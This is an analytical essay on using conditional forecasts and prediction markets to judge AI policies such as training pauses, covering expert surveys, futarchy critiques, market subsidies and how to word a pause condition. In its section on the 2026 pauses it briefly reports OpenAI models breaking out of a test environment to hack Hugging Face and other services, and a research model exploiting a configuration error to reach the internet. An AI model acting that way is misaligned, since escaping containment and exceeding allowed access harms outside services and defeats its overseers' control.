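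Survey respondents also estimated how much each of six policies would change growth and workforce participation, first in general and then in the rapid scenario. As in the study of biological risk, the second set of estimates adds a policy to a fixed level of AI ability. But respondents estimated the policy's effect directly, instead of giving separate forecasts with and without it. This makes the question's purpose clearer, although observing a single future, either with or without the policy, can't settle the answer.

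Support for the policies differed between groups. Among economists, 72% favoured retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37% favoured a universal basic income and 14% favoured a job guarantee. The general public supported both retraining and the broader programmes. These percentages measure support for the policies rather than forecasts of their effects, since someone can think a basic income would reduce growth and still want one.

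### Catastrophe and the pace of AI

FRI used similar scenarios in the ninth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their forecasts of a global catastrophe, meaning that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

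| Median expert's forecast of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

FRI summarizes this as a fivefold increase, which fits the two later dates. By 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, though it depends on a very small forecast for slow progress. Participants who expected faster progress to be more dangerous argued that it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

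In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. FRI also divided each person's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

These figures suggest that the experts expected risks unrelated to AI to be about the same in both scenarios. With rapid progress, the total risk exceeds the AI-related risk by about five percentage points. With slow progress, an AI-related risk of 2% that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about five points. The change in AI's share would then come almost entirely from the change in AI-related risk. Medians don't have to add up in this way, so the match may be partly luck.

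A share of two-thirds doesn't mean that stopping AI would remove two-thirds of the danger. Some participants thought AI would play a part in almost any catastrophe, so a war or epidemic might count as AI-related even if it could have happened without AI. Stopping AI would also remove whatever protection it offers, such as faster vaccine development.

The cybercrime forecasts in the same survey show why the gap between scenarios is hard to treat as an effect. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Since the AI systems of 2030 can't cause losses in 2026, the experts must have taken rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already improving quickly, or that criminals were already using it more. The median forecasts for 2031 were further apart,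 at $46 billion and $70 billion, but a policy adopted in 2027 would not change the part of that gap that comes from a difference already present in 2026.

LEAP's median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. The forecast doesn't include the risk of catastrophe with and without a restriction, whereas the biological study estimated risk with and without screening.

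### What happens to AI after a shock

In the economic study and the LEAP survey, the pace of AI is the condition, and growth or catastrophe is the outcome. To learn whether a war would delay AGI, a policymaker needs forecasts with the war as the condition and the timing of AGI as the outcome. Reversing the published forecasts would not provide these.

For example, suppose AI progress has a 25% chance of being rapid and is otherwise slow. The experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. In 2,000 futures, 500 have rapid progress, and 25 of those have a catastrophe. The other 1,500 have slow progress, and 15 of those have a catastrophe. Progress was rapid in 25 of the 40 futures with a catastrophe, so someone who learned only that a catastrophe had happened should raise her estimate that progress had been rapid from 25% to 62.5%.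 The catastrophe would not have caused the rapid progress, though, and might well stop further progress.

The rapid scenario also leaves out many of the shocks that worry policymakers. A forecaster who thinks a war over Taiwan would prevent rapid progress will consider such a war unlikely when she assumes that AI surpasses people by 2030. Her growth forecast of 4% then reflects the low chance of war as well as the effects of AI. If the chip factories stopped working in 2027, she would need to reconsider how likely the rapid scenario was before using that forecast.

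Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Asking for those probabilities again, with and without a blockade of Taiwan in 2027, would show how respondents expect a blockade to change the probability of each scenario. The answers could then be combined with the growth forecasts, as long as respondents also said whether a blockade would change growth within each scenario.

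## Conditional betting markets and thin trading

FRI paid the participants in its conditional-trees study a fixed fee. A betting market rewards people for being right, which should attract those who know something about the question. But a conditional market returns every stake if the condition fails, so informed people have almost no reason to trade when the condition is as unlikely as a national pause on AI training.

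### From prices to policy

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes no billion-dollar disaster before 2035, but refunds buyers unless Congress passes a pause by the end of 2028. A second contract pays on the same outcome, but refunds buyers if Congress does pass a pause by then. If the first trades at 90 cents and the second at 85, the prices imply a 10% risk of disaster with a pause and 15% without. A legislator might take the five-point difference as a reason to vote for the pause.

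Robin Hanson has proposed using such differences to make decisions. A company's board could compare the expected share price if it fires the chief executive with the price if it doesn't. For governments, his mildest proposal is to let anyone open markets of this kind and let legislators consult them. In a stronger version, a bill fails if market prices clearly indicate that it would reduce an official measure of national welfare. In the full version, which Hanson calls *futarchy*, elected representatives define the measure of welfare, and a policy becomes law if market prices clearly indicate that welfare would be higher with the policy than without it.

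The measure matters a great deal for AI. If it counted only national income over the next few years, a pause would probably look bad even if the pause prevented a later disaster.

An AI company could sell the pause contract cheaply to make a pause look dangerous. Other traders can be expected to correct the price only if doing so is profitable. If it is, the usual argument is that they would buy the contract until the price recovered, and the attempt would only transfer the company's money to better-informed people.

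### Why wrong prices can last

Suppose a pause has a 1.5% chance of passing, the figure that Claude Opus 5 gave. A contract conditional on the pause costs 50 cents, and a trader knows it is worth 60. She gains an average of 10 cents if the pause passes and nothing otherwise, so her expected return is

0.015 × 10/50 = 0.003

That is 0.3% for the whole time her money is locked up. Without the condition, the same knowledge would have earned her 20%.

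*How AI will save prediction markets* explains why even skilled traders avoid long contracts. If a year-long contract offers an expected gain of 5% and US Treasury bonds pay 6%, traders buy the bonds and the contract's price stays wrong. At a 6% interest rate, the condition in the example would have to be at least 30% likely for a year-long bet to be worth making.

If the condition has only a 1.5% chance of being met, the price can be far wrong without giving traders a reason to correct it. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and a trader is certain that it will pay $1 if a pause passes. Her expected gain is 1.5% of 80 cents, or 1.2 cents. That is 6% of her stake, no better than the bonds. By the same calculation, selling the contract at 80 cents returns no more than the bonds, even if the seller is certain that it will pay nothing if a pause passes. Traders therefore have no financial reason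 to correct any price between 20 and 80 cents, whatever the true probability.

A shorter wait helps, because traders give up less interest. If Congress had only three months to pass the pause, the bonds would earn about 1.5%. But even a trader certain of the outcome would earn no more than that by correcting a 50-cent price.

Forecasters can instead calculate the conditional forecast from two ordinary contracts, which are never refunded. One pays $1 if there is a pause, and the other pays $1 if there are both a pause and a disaster. If the first costs 1.5 cents and the second 0.75 cents, the implied chance of a disaster given a pause is 50%. An error of a fifth of a cent in the second price, to 0.95 cents, would raise the forecast by 13 points, to 63%. On a platform that quotes only whole cents, traders couldn't express any of these prices.

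Traders also have little to gain from correcting the error. To sell the overpriced contract, a trader has to put up 99.05 cents for an expected gain of 0.2 cents.

Errors of this size are common. jonbecker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, a study of 72.1 million trades on the regulated US exchange Kalshi, found that contracts priced at 5 cents paid out only 4.18% of the time. That gap of 0.8 cents is four times the error in the example. More generally, unlikely events were overpriced. The joint event is always less likely than the condition, so if the overpricing is proportionally worse for less likely events, the calculated forecast will be too high.

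A small number of traders seem to keep prices accurate. *How AI will save prediction markets* cites an analysis of the full transaction history of the cryptocurrency-based exchange Polymarket, in which about 3% of accounts counted as skilled winners and took over 30% of the gains. These traders can choose among thousands of markets, and a market conditional on an unlikely AI pause would be one of the least rewarding.

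### What traders were betting on in 2026

Prediction markets grew from millions to billions of dollars in monthly trading, according to *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. One Polymarket question, on how often Elon Musk would post on social media that week, had attracted $686,000.

Markets on limits to AI were much smaller. The table lists four of them, with a market on Anthropic's stock-market listing for comparison.

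| Question | Platform | Price | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will one of four AI companies pause research for safety reasons before 2027? | Kalshi | 10–13% in June 2026 | $27,258 by early 2026 |
| Will any part of the United States pass a moratorium on AI data centres before 2027? | Polymarket | 97% in April 2026 | $38,162 by June 2026 |
| Will the US government remove public access to another major AI model in 2026? | Polymarket | 44% in July 2026 | $5,500 |
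| Will the United States enact an AI safety bill in 2025? | Polymarket | closed | $110,000 |
| When will Anthropic's shares start trading? | Polymarket | several dates | $6 million by 28 October 2026 |

The first volume figure comes from Kalshi's market *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. By June 2026 trading in that market had nearly stopped. The tracking site ClearMarket showed a price of 10% and $4 of trading in the previous 24 hours. It put total volume at about $5,000, much less than the first figure. Solflare, which lists the same market, showed a price of 13% that month.

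Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* counted 260 traders in the data-centre market, and its *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025* counted 499 in the safety-bill market. The figures for access to AI models come from Orrery's *The market moved*. By contrast, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports that the markets on Anthropic's listing had together attracted tens of millions of dollars.

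None of these markets is conditional. Traders bet only on whether an event that could serve as a condition will happen, not on what AI risk or progress would look like afterwards. None of the markets is about a treaty. The closest thing to a market on the consequences is still Manifold's play-money questions about Taiwan and extinction, described earlier, which had at most 15 traders each.

Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* lists a price of 97% for a data-centre moratorium. A ban anywhere in the country counts, so a Yes is nearly certain. A pair of conditional markets would therefore have almost no trading in its "no moratorium" branch, which is the opposite of the problem with an unlikely pause. The pair would also give little information about a national policy.

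Interest in pauses grew after leading AI executives called for slower progress in September 2026. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported a new bet on whether one condition, a training pause by Anthropic, would be met that month. The article told investors that 40% was too high to ignore because traders had real money at risk, but it did not say how much.

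If the 40% probability was roughly right, a pause by Anthropic would have been a far better condition for a market than a national pause. A trader who paid 50 cents for a contract she thought was worth 60 could have expected an 8% return, and she would have got her money back within weeks if there was no pause. The low probability of the condition therefore can't be the only reason conditional markets on AI are so rare.

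Another reason for thin trading is lack of interest. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* argues that a story must already be big for its market to attract enough traders to be informative, and that questions on health and climate have done badly. A company's pause may be big news, but its effect on the chance of a disaster by 2035 is a more technical question, and traders would have to wait nine years for the answer.

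### Dynomight's coins

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 essay by Dynomight, raises a problem that more money in the market would not solve. It sets thin trading aside and assumes that every price is a perfect conditional probability. Such a price can still mislead because of common causes, as in the example of a pause that follows a shock. Futarchy's supporters often reply that this problem disappears if prices determine the decision, since no politician's hidden motives or secret briefings are then involved. Dynomight uses thought experiments with coins to show that a problem remains.

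In the first, a contract pays $1 if a bent coin lands heads. A trader who thinks the chance of heads is 40% should pay up to 40 cents.

In the second, a laser scan and a computer simulation will first reveal the coin's true chance of heads. If it is at least 50%, the toss goes ahead. Otherwise, she gets her money back. Suppose her estimate is 40% because she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. The coin will be tossed only if the chance is 60%, so the contract is worth 60 cents whenever the bet stands. She should therefore pay up to 60 cents, even though she thinks the coin's overall chance of heads is 40%.

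The third replaces the scan with a market, and the toss goes ahead if the final price is above 50 cents. Other traders may know things about the coin that she doesn't, so a high final price would be some evidence for heads. So she should still pay more than 40 cents, although Dynomight expects the difference to be less than 10 cents because a price is a weaker signal than a scan.

This might not matter if the best option still had the highest price. Dynomight's last example has two coins, and only the one with the higher price will be tossed. A trader is sure that coin A has a 60% chance of heads. She thinks coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. She therefore thinks A is slightly more likely to land heads. But if B always lands tails, other traders may find out. B's price will then collapse, and she will get her money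 back because B won't be tossed.

Let r be the chance that other traders would discover an always-tails coin in time. If the bet on B goes ahead, the chance of heads is

0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41 × (1 − r))

This is 74% when r is 50%, and it passes 60% when r is about 4%, so even a small chance that somebody else will investigate makes her pay more for B.

Dynomight also ran an experiment with coins, which confirmed that traders bid on what the decision itself would reveal. This is good evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how large or common the effect would be in policy markets, because the experiment was designed to produce it.

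In a less artificial case, the carmaker Ford ran conditional markets in the mid-2000s on whether new features would interest customers if Ford tested them in market research. Traders were too optimistic about features with low and middling prices. They may have reasoned that an odd idea, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, must have merit if managers chose to test it, but ordinary over-optimism would explain the same pattern. Ford abandoned the markets' original design halfway through because settling the bets would have revealed its research to everyone trading.

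Dynomight proves that changing the payout rule cannot remove the distortion. Suppose two traders agree that there is a 50% chance prices will favour a pause, and that in worlds where they do, a pause would have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. In worlds where prices go against a pause, one trader thinks it would have a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, and the other thinks 30%. Averaged over all worlds, their interventional forecasts are 80% and 60%. But bets on the pause stand only in worlds where prices favour it, and the traders agree about those worlds, so they will pay the same price for the contract under any payout rule.

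### Does the better option still win?

Hanson replies that prices will settle on whichever conditional estimate wins the most bets, and that a decision-maker should use that estimate. Other defenders accept that the price of an option may not measure its effect but argue that this doesn't matter as long as the better option has the higher price.

One reader of Dynomight's essay argued this using the example of a market on cancer treatments, one of which is amputating the patient's left leg. Amputation is nearly always a terrible idea, but there is a 1% chance that scans will show it to be the best treatment. Traders can bid up its price cheaply because they will almost certainly get their money back. But they stop once the price is high enough that doctors might amputate without waiting for the scans, since the traders could then lose money. The prices of unlikely options are therefore unreliable,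 but the highest-priced option should still be a good one.

The example of the two coins supports this reply. If other traders always discover what coin B is, it will be tossed only when it is certain to land heads, and coin A will be tossed the rest of the time. The overall chance of heads is then 84%, compared with 60% from always tossing A. If nobody investigates, the worst result is tossing B, with a 59% chance of heads, instead of A. The mistake could be larger if traders greatly overestimated how much research others were doing, but anyone who noticed this could profit by betting against them.

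However, the reply fails for a national pause, because Congress makes the decision. Buying the pause contract doesn't make a pause more likely, so the price can still reflect a shock that might cause one. Opus 5's paired forecasts rank a pause far below inaction, even in the invented world where a pause halves the risk.

Hanson's remedy is to let the decision-makers trade too. But the rules of the Kalshi market on AI companies, as Solflare lists them, bar anyone with important non-public information from trading. That would exclude most of the people choosing whether to pause.

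Suppose instead that Congress promised to follow the prices. Another critic of futarchy argues that traders' beliefs about what an approval means could still lead to bad decisions. His example is a giant bronze bull in Times Square that costs half a billion dollars and does no good. If traders believe that a country approves such things only when times are good, "bull approved" becomes a bet on good times, and its price rises. Conversely, a useful bailout could be rejected because traders would take its approval as a sign that a crisis was coming.

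A pause in AI development resembles the bailout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. The risk of a disaster is 20% if it is dangerous and 2% if it is fairly safe, and a pause cuts each risk by a quarter, to 15% and 1.5%. On average, a pause would lower the risk from 11% to 8.25%. Traders don't know which case is true, but they assume that prices will favour a pause only if somebody discovers that AI is dangerous. They therefore put the risk at 15% with a pause and 11% without. Because these prices make a pause look harmful, it isn't adopted, all the bets on it are refunded, and nobody loses money for having assumed the wrong thing.

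The example depends on traders not knowing how dangerous AI is and on the pause having a modest effect. If traders learned that AI was dangerous, they would put the risk at 15% with a pause and 20% without, so the pause would look safer. If instead a pause halved the risk, they would put it at 10% with a pause and 11% without, and the pause would look safer even though they took approval as bad news. The first reply is therefore strongest when prices control the decision, the policy has a large effect and traders know roughly what state the world is in, which is much of what people dispute about AI.

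### Deciding by lottery

There are two ways to build occasional randomization into a market, and they have different weaknesses.

In one version, all bets stand, but a coin toss replaces the normal decision in a small share of cases. This barely changes the prices, because in most worlds with a pause, somebody still had a reason for it. If prices would favour a pause in 80% of the worlds where AI is dangerous, tossing a coin in 5% of cases lowers the share of those worlds with a pause only to 78.5%.

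In the other version, bets stand only when the lottery makes the decision, so the price estimates the true effect. If the lottery decides 1% of cases and is equally likely to choose a pause or no pause, a bet on the pause branch stands 0.5% of the time. The trader who pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents now expects a return of 0.1%.

Supporters suggest scaling up the stakes to make up for this. A lottery has known odds that nobody can influence, so a company could safely sell claims that pay $1 only if the lottery picks the pause. A fair price would be half a cent per claim. The trader could use these claims in place of cash, and backing a 50-cent bet would cost her a quarter of a cent. Her expected gain is 0.5% of 10 cents, or 0.05 cents, which is 20% of what she spent and the same return she would have earned in a market with no condition.

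If she did the same for a pause that Congress decides in the usual way, the claims would be ordinary bets on a pause. Their fair price would be 1.5 cents per dollar, or 0.75 cents to back her 50-cent contract, and her expected gain would be 0.15 cents. But nobody knows the true odds, and a seller would charge extra in case the buyers had inside information. If the claims were overpriced by about a fifth, like the 5-cent contracts on Kalshi, she would overpay by 0.147 cents and lose nearly her whole gain.

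Traders can also manipulate the lottery version if legislators use its prices. Suppose legislators follow the prices 80% of the time when the lottery doesn't decide, and a pause would cost a company $1 billion. If the company's bets determined which policy the prices favored, it could afford to risk $158 billion, because it would lose that money only 0.5% of the time. Honest traders would need comparable sums to counter its bets. Cheap claims would make it easier for honest traders and the company to raise the money.

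These are reasons to doubt the design even where a lottery is possible, which it isn't for a national pause.

Some supporters would spread the cost over many questions. An organizer could open 1,000 markets and announce that one, chosen at random, will count and the rest will be void. Since only one set of bets can stand, traders can use the same money in all of them. In 2022, Dynomight similarly suggested collecting a hundred proposals for experiments, running a random 5% of them, refunding the bets on the others, and using the prices as a guide to the experiments that weren't run.

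This could suit a grant-maker choosing among AI safety projects like the 18 that FutureSearch forecast. But the organizer must be able to carry out whichever decision is drawn, and nobody can do that for a national pause.

Part of the idea works without a lottery. A pause either passes or doesn't, so an exchange could accept the same 50 cents as collateral for a bet on each branch. A trader already betting on the "no pause" branch could then bet on the other without giving up any more interest, and her expected return of 0.3% would all be profit. But at that rate, she would have to stake $100,000 to earn $300 for a day spent studying the effects of a pause.

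### What a subsidy can buy

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, propose that AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropists pay to make markets on AI's effects worth trading. A student choosing a career, for example, might want to know how many bookkeepers there will be in five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wages for about 830 occupations, and a market could cover each occupation one, two and five years ahead. The essay also calls for markets on AI benchmarks, partly because it would be informative to see AI progress quickly while employment changes slowly.

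Fradkin and colleagues say such markets haven't developed because companies don't yet want to insure themselves against AI's effects on jobs, long contracts tie up money, and few people want to trade where nobody else does. A sponsor can break this cycle by offering to take either side of the bets itself, at the risk of losing money, or by paying other people to post offers that narrow the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Polymarket already lets sponsors pay for such offers.

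The proposal's contracts cover only outcomes. Fradkin and colleagues require a result that anyone can check, a data series that will continue unchanged, a quantity too large for a trader to manipulate, and a subject people care about. A question on whether AI will have *caused* sales of a breakfast cereal to double fails because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. A conditional contract on employment if Congress passes a pause would avoid the word "caused" and could be settled from official figures. But its price would have all the interpretation problems described above, and the contract would be hard to subsidize.

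Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, a subsidy method the essay cites, shows why. An automated trader always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula, and the sponsor covers its losses. For a yes-or-no contract that starts at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln(2), where b is an amount of money the sponsor chooses. Someone who correctly moves the price from p to q expects to gain b × D(q, p), where D is the measure of change used for VOI.

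If the market maker's liquidity parameter, b, is $10,000, the sponsor can lose at most $6,931. A trader who correctly raises the price from 50 to 60 cents stakes $2,231 and expects to gain $201. If the contract is conditional on a pause that has a 1.5% chance of happening, her expected gain falls to $3.

The sponsor could make b 67 times as large. Its worst loss would rise to about $462,000, but its expected loss would still be under $7,000 because it would lose money only if a pause passed. The trader could again expect to gain $201, but she would have to stake $149,000, for a return of about 0.14%. This is below the earlier 0.3% because the price rises as she buys. A bigger subsidy lets her bet more money but does not raise her return per dollar.

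The sponsor could instead pay interest on locked stakes. At 6% a year, the sponsor would pay about $8,900 on the trader's $149,000 to give her a reason to make a correction worth $201.

Paying people to post offers has a different weakness. These payments don't depend on the condition, so they could produce a narrow spread even for a very unlikely pause. In an ordinary market, someone who posts offers around the wrong price soon loses money to better-informed traders. Those traders rarely bother when the condition has only a 1.5% chance of being met, so the spread could be narrow even though the forecast is poor.

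For likelier conditions, such as a pause by one company with a probability of 40%, a subsidy could do much more good, because informed traders would then have a reason to respond. Fradkin and colleagues call the amount of money needed an open question that they would like to test. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) also leaves open whether large professional investors narrow spreads and improve prices, and offers a research design for finding out.

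AI companies have the money and interest to sponsor these markets, but they would also be the main targets of a pause. A trader who commented on the essay warned that a few sponsors with similar views could produce heavy trading and confident forecasts without adding new information.

A prediction market's sponsor can also supply the data that settles its contracts. The publisher PYMNTS announced a market on AI's effects with the exchange Crypto.com on 31 August (Webster 2026, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*). According to PYMNTS's *The AI Prediction Market*, contracts settle on the company's own monthly and quarterly measurements of AI adoption. Fradkin and colleagues warn against contracts that depend on one company's data, so they would probably object to this arrangement.

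*How AI will save prediction markets* asks why anyone should subsidize a market when they could pay the informed traders directly. Metaculus comes close to doing this in its tournament on jobs and automation. After Fradkin and colleagues called the incentives on Metaculus small, an employee replied that the tournament has a $35,000 prize pool and that Metaculus also pays professional forecasters to take part.

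A sponsor would learn more about the effects of a pause for the same money by paying forecasters to study the question and explain their answers than by funding a betting market. If a pause has a 1.5% chance, traders who bet on its effects will get their money back 98.5% of the time, so they have almost nothing to lose if they are wrong. The essay argues against relying on paid experts because they have nothing to lose. That is a good argument for betting on employment in 2028, when every bet will be settled, but a much weaker one for betting on the effects of a pause.

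## Wording and settling a question about a pause, ban or war

A sponsor can reward a conditional forecast only if someone can tell whether the condition happened. In 2026, this became a practical problem for forecasts about AI pauses, when leading companies stopped parts of their training several times. The phrase "if an AI pause occurs" doesn't specify whether partial stops like these count.

### The pauses of 2026

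In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the pause affected only some aspects of training and that smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in "certain frontier training" and says a large run stayed on hold until 28 August.

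OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October. On 22 October, anyone relying on public statements could have thought the pause had lasted nearly four weeks, although it had ended after about one week.

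Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk training environments. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him calling a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" that same day. He evidently didn't regard the delay as a pause of that kind, but it might count as one under the wording of a forecasting question.

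The US government did less to stop training. Its June order limited who could use two Anthropic models by suspending foreign nationals' access. The White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump and six technology companies signed, covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not halt anything. The Associated Press describes it as voluntary.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). During the pause, developers couldn't train, modify or fine-tune systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, or deploy any they hadn't already released. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and Sanders plans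 to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The last two columns of the table apply two possible readings of "an AI pause".

| Event in 2026 | What stopped | A company stops some training | The government stops frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | One kind of training on some models | Yes | No |
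| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, August | Training in riskier environments | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, announced in November | The start of pretraining for one model | Unclear | No |
| US access order, June | Foreign nationals' use of two models | No | No |
| White House accord, September | Nothing | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Nothing so far | Only if it passes | Only if it passes |

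How someone reads the word "pause" can change a forecast as much as a disagreement about AI would. The forecaster in the first example of a conditional pair gave AGI by 2035 a 25% chance if governments imposed a pause and 45% overall. Someone who shared all her beliefs but counted any company's pause would have thought the condition almost certain by August 2026, so their forecast "if a pause occurs" would be about 45%.

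### What a condition has to fix

A good condition specifies who acts and how binding the action is. One company's pause leaves its rivals free to continue, and it is easier to abandon than a law because the company can end it whenever it likes. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

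The condition also has to name the restricted activity. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. If Congress made this wait compulsory, it would be a binding government restriction, but developers could still train models in other ways. If the condition includes a size limit, it also has to state the number. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, so the meaning of "models covered by the act" could change while a question was open.

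Dates cause more trouble than they seem to. A condition that named the 2026 bill by its number would fail if the next Congress passed the same text under a new one. Duration is hard to check when only the company knows whether training has resumed, as OpenAI's September pause showed. That is a reason to prefer conditions that a judge can settle from a published legal text. The following condition does this:

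> By 31 December 2028, a US federal law or binding federal order takes effect that bars private developers in the United States from using more than 10²⁶ operations to train any AI model. Its text sets a term of at least 180 days or gives no end date. Company promises and rules that let developers train such models under licence do not count. Three lawyers, named before the question opens, settle the question by majority vote within 30 days, using the published text.

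None of the company pauses of 2026 would count. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would, because it has no fixed end date.

Either of two small changes would give this condition a very different meaning. The first replaces "its text sets a term of at least 180 days" with "it stays in force for at least 180 days". The second drops the law and requires only that 180 days pass in which no private developer in the United States trains a model above the limit. The next table gives invented counts of the relevant futures out of 1,000.

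| Kind of future | Futures | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect, but Congress repeals it within 180 days | 20 | 9 |
| Law takes effect and lasts | 30 | 6 |
| No law, but a war over Taiwan stops large training runs for 180 days | 50 | 5 |

With the original wording, AGI arrives in 15 of 50 futures, or 30%. If the law has to last, the figure is 6 of 30, or 20%. If any 180-day gap in training counts, it is 11 of 80, or 14%, and most of those futures contain a war. A legislator deciding how to vote should ask for the first forecast, because she can't choose whether a later Congress keeps the law. That forecast still has the common-cause problem, which no definition of a pause removes.

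One question in FRI's adversarial collaboration was about two major powers being "officially at war" for a year. States can fight without declaring war, so a judge who read the wording literally might answer No during a very large conflict. A condition based on chip exports, such as an 80% fall for 90 days while Chinese forces blockade Taiwan, would be closer to what matters for AI. But it would already include much of the damage that the forecaster is supposed to estimate, so the forecast would apply to a severe blockade rather than an average one.

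### When a pause hides the outcome

The outcome needs to be defined as precisely as the condition. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Human performance was fixed at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as people improve. A footnote in the same post describes AGI as a commercial system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, so a system could meet the survey's definition but not the footnote's.

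The definition of AGI in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step estimate also requires cheap, capable robots and running costs no higher than a human wage. A purely digital system that cost three times that wage to run could meet FRI's definition but not theirs. A ban on large training runs might delay the two kinds of AGI by very different amounts.

A ban on superintelligence might also prohibit the outcome being forecast. Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and a system that met FRI's definition of AGI would arguably qualify. Forecasters asked about "AGI by 2035 if Congress bans superintelligence" would then mainly be predicting whether someone will break the law or build AGI abroad. TechRadar points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far. Forecasters would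 have to predict that decision too.

A pause can also hide evidence of AGI. Suppose that a week before the bill's pause begins, a company finishes a system with all the abilities FRI lists. The company can't release it, so it isn't commercially available and doesn't count as AGI. Even without the commercial test, settling the question would depend on outsiders learning what the system could do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some running of frontier models in its research clusters as well as training. A long pause of that kind could delay the tests that would show a model's abilities.

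In the invented timelines example above, a pause lowered the chance of AGI by 2035 from 50% to 30%. If judges always recognized AGI without a pause but only half the time with one, the chance of the question resolving yes would be 50% without a pause and 15% with one. The pause would seem to lower the chance of AGI by 35 points instead of 20. One solution is to ask whether AGI *exists* and to let a few judges see confidential test results. A company would have to agree in advance to share those results, and in a war its government might forbid it.

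### Reciprocal scoring

Even a perfectly worded question may not be settled for decades, and the effect of a pause can never be observed directly. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting each other. An organizer divides people with strong records into two separate teams. Each person forecasts the other team's median answer, and the prize grows as the squared distance from that median shrinks. The organizer can score the forecasts as soon as both teams have answered.

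Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the argument that forecasters rewarded for matching each other's answers have a reason to answer honestly rather than guess what is popular. Because they can't communicate, they need an obvious answer to converge on. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural choice is the most accurate answer.

But forecasters could also agree on a different answer. In one example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all write zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. However, if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, only 500 million can win.

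The paper also gives a formal model. A forecaster cares to some degree, α, about being close to the truth, and the organizer's prize adds a weight, π, on being close to the average of the others. Her best report is

f = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

If everyone does independent and unbiased research, her best guess of the others' average is her own estimate of the truth, so she reports it. A larger prize also makes research more worthwhile. The argument is weaker if a well-known number already exists. Suppose she estimates 30% from her own research but expects everyone else to copy a website's 50%. If the two numbers get equal weight, she reports 40%. Forecasts of AGI are widely published, so this is a serious risk for AI questions.

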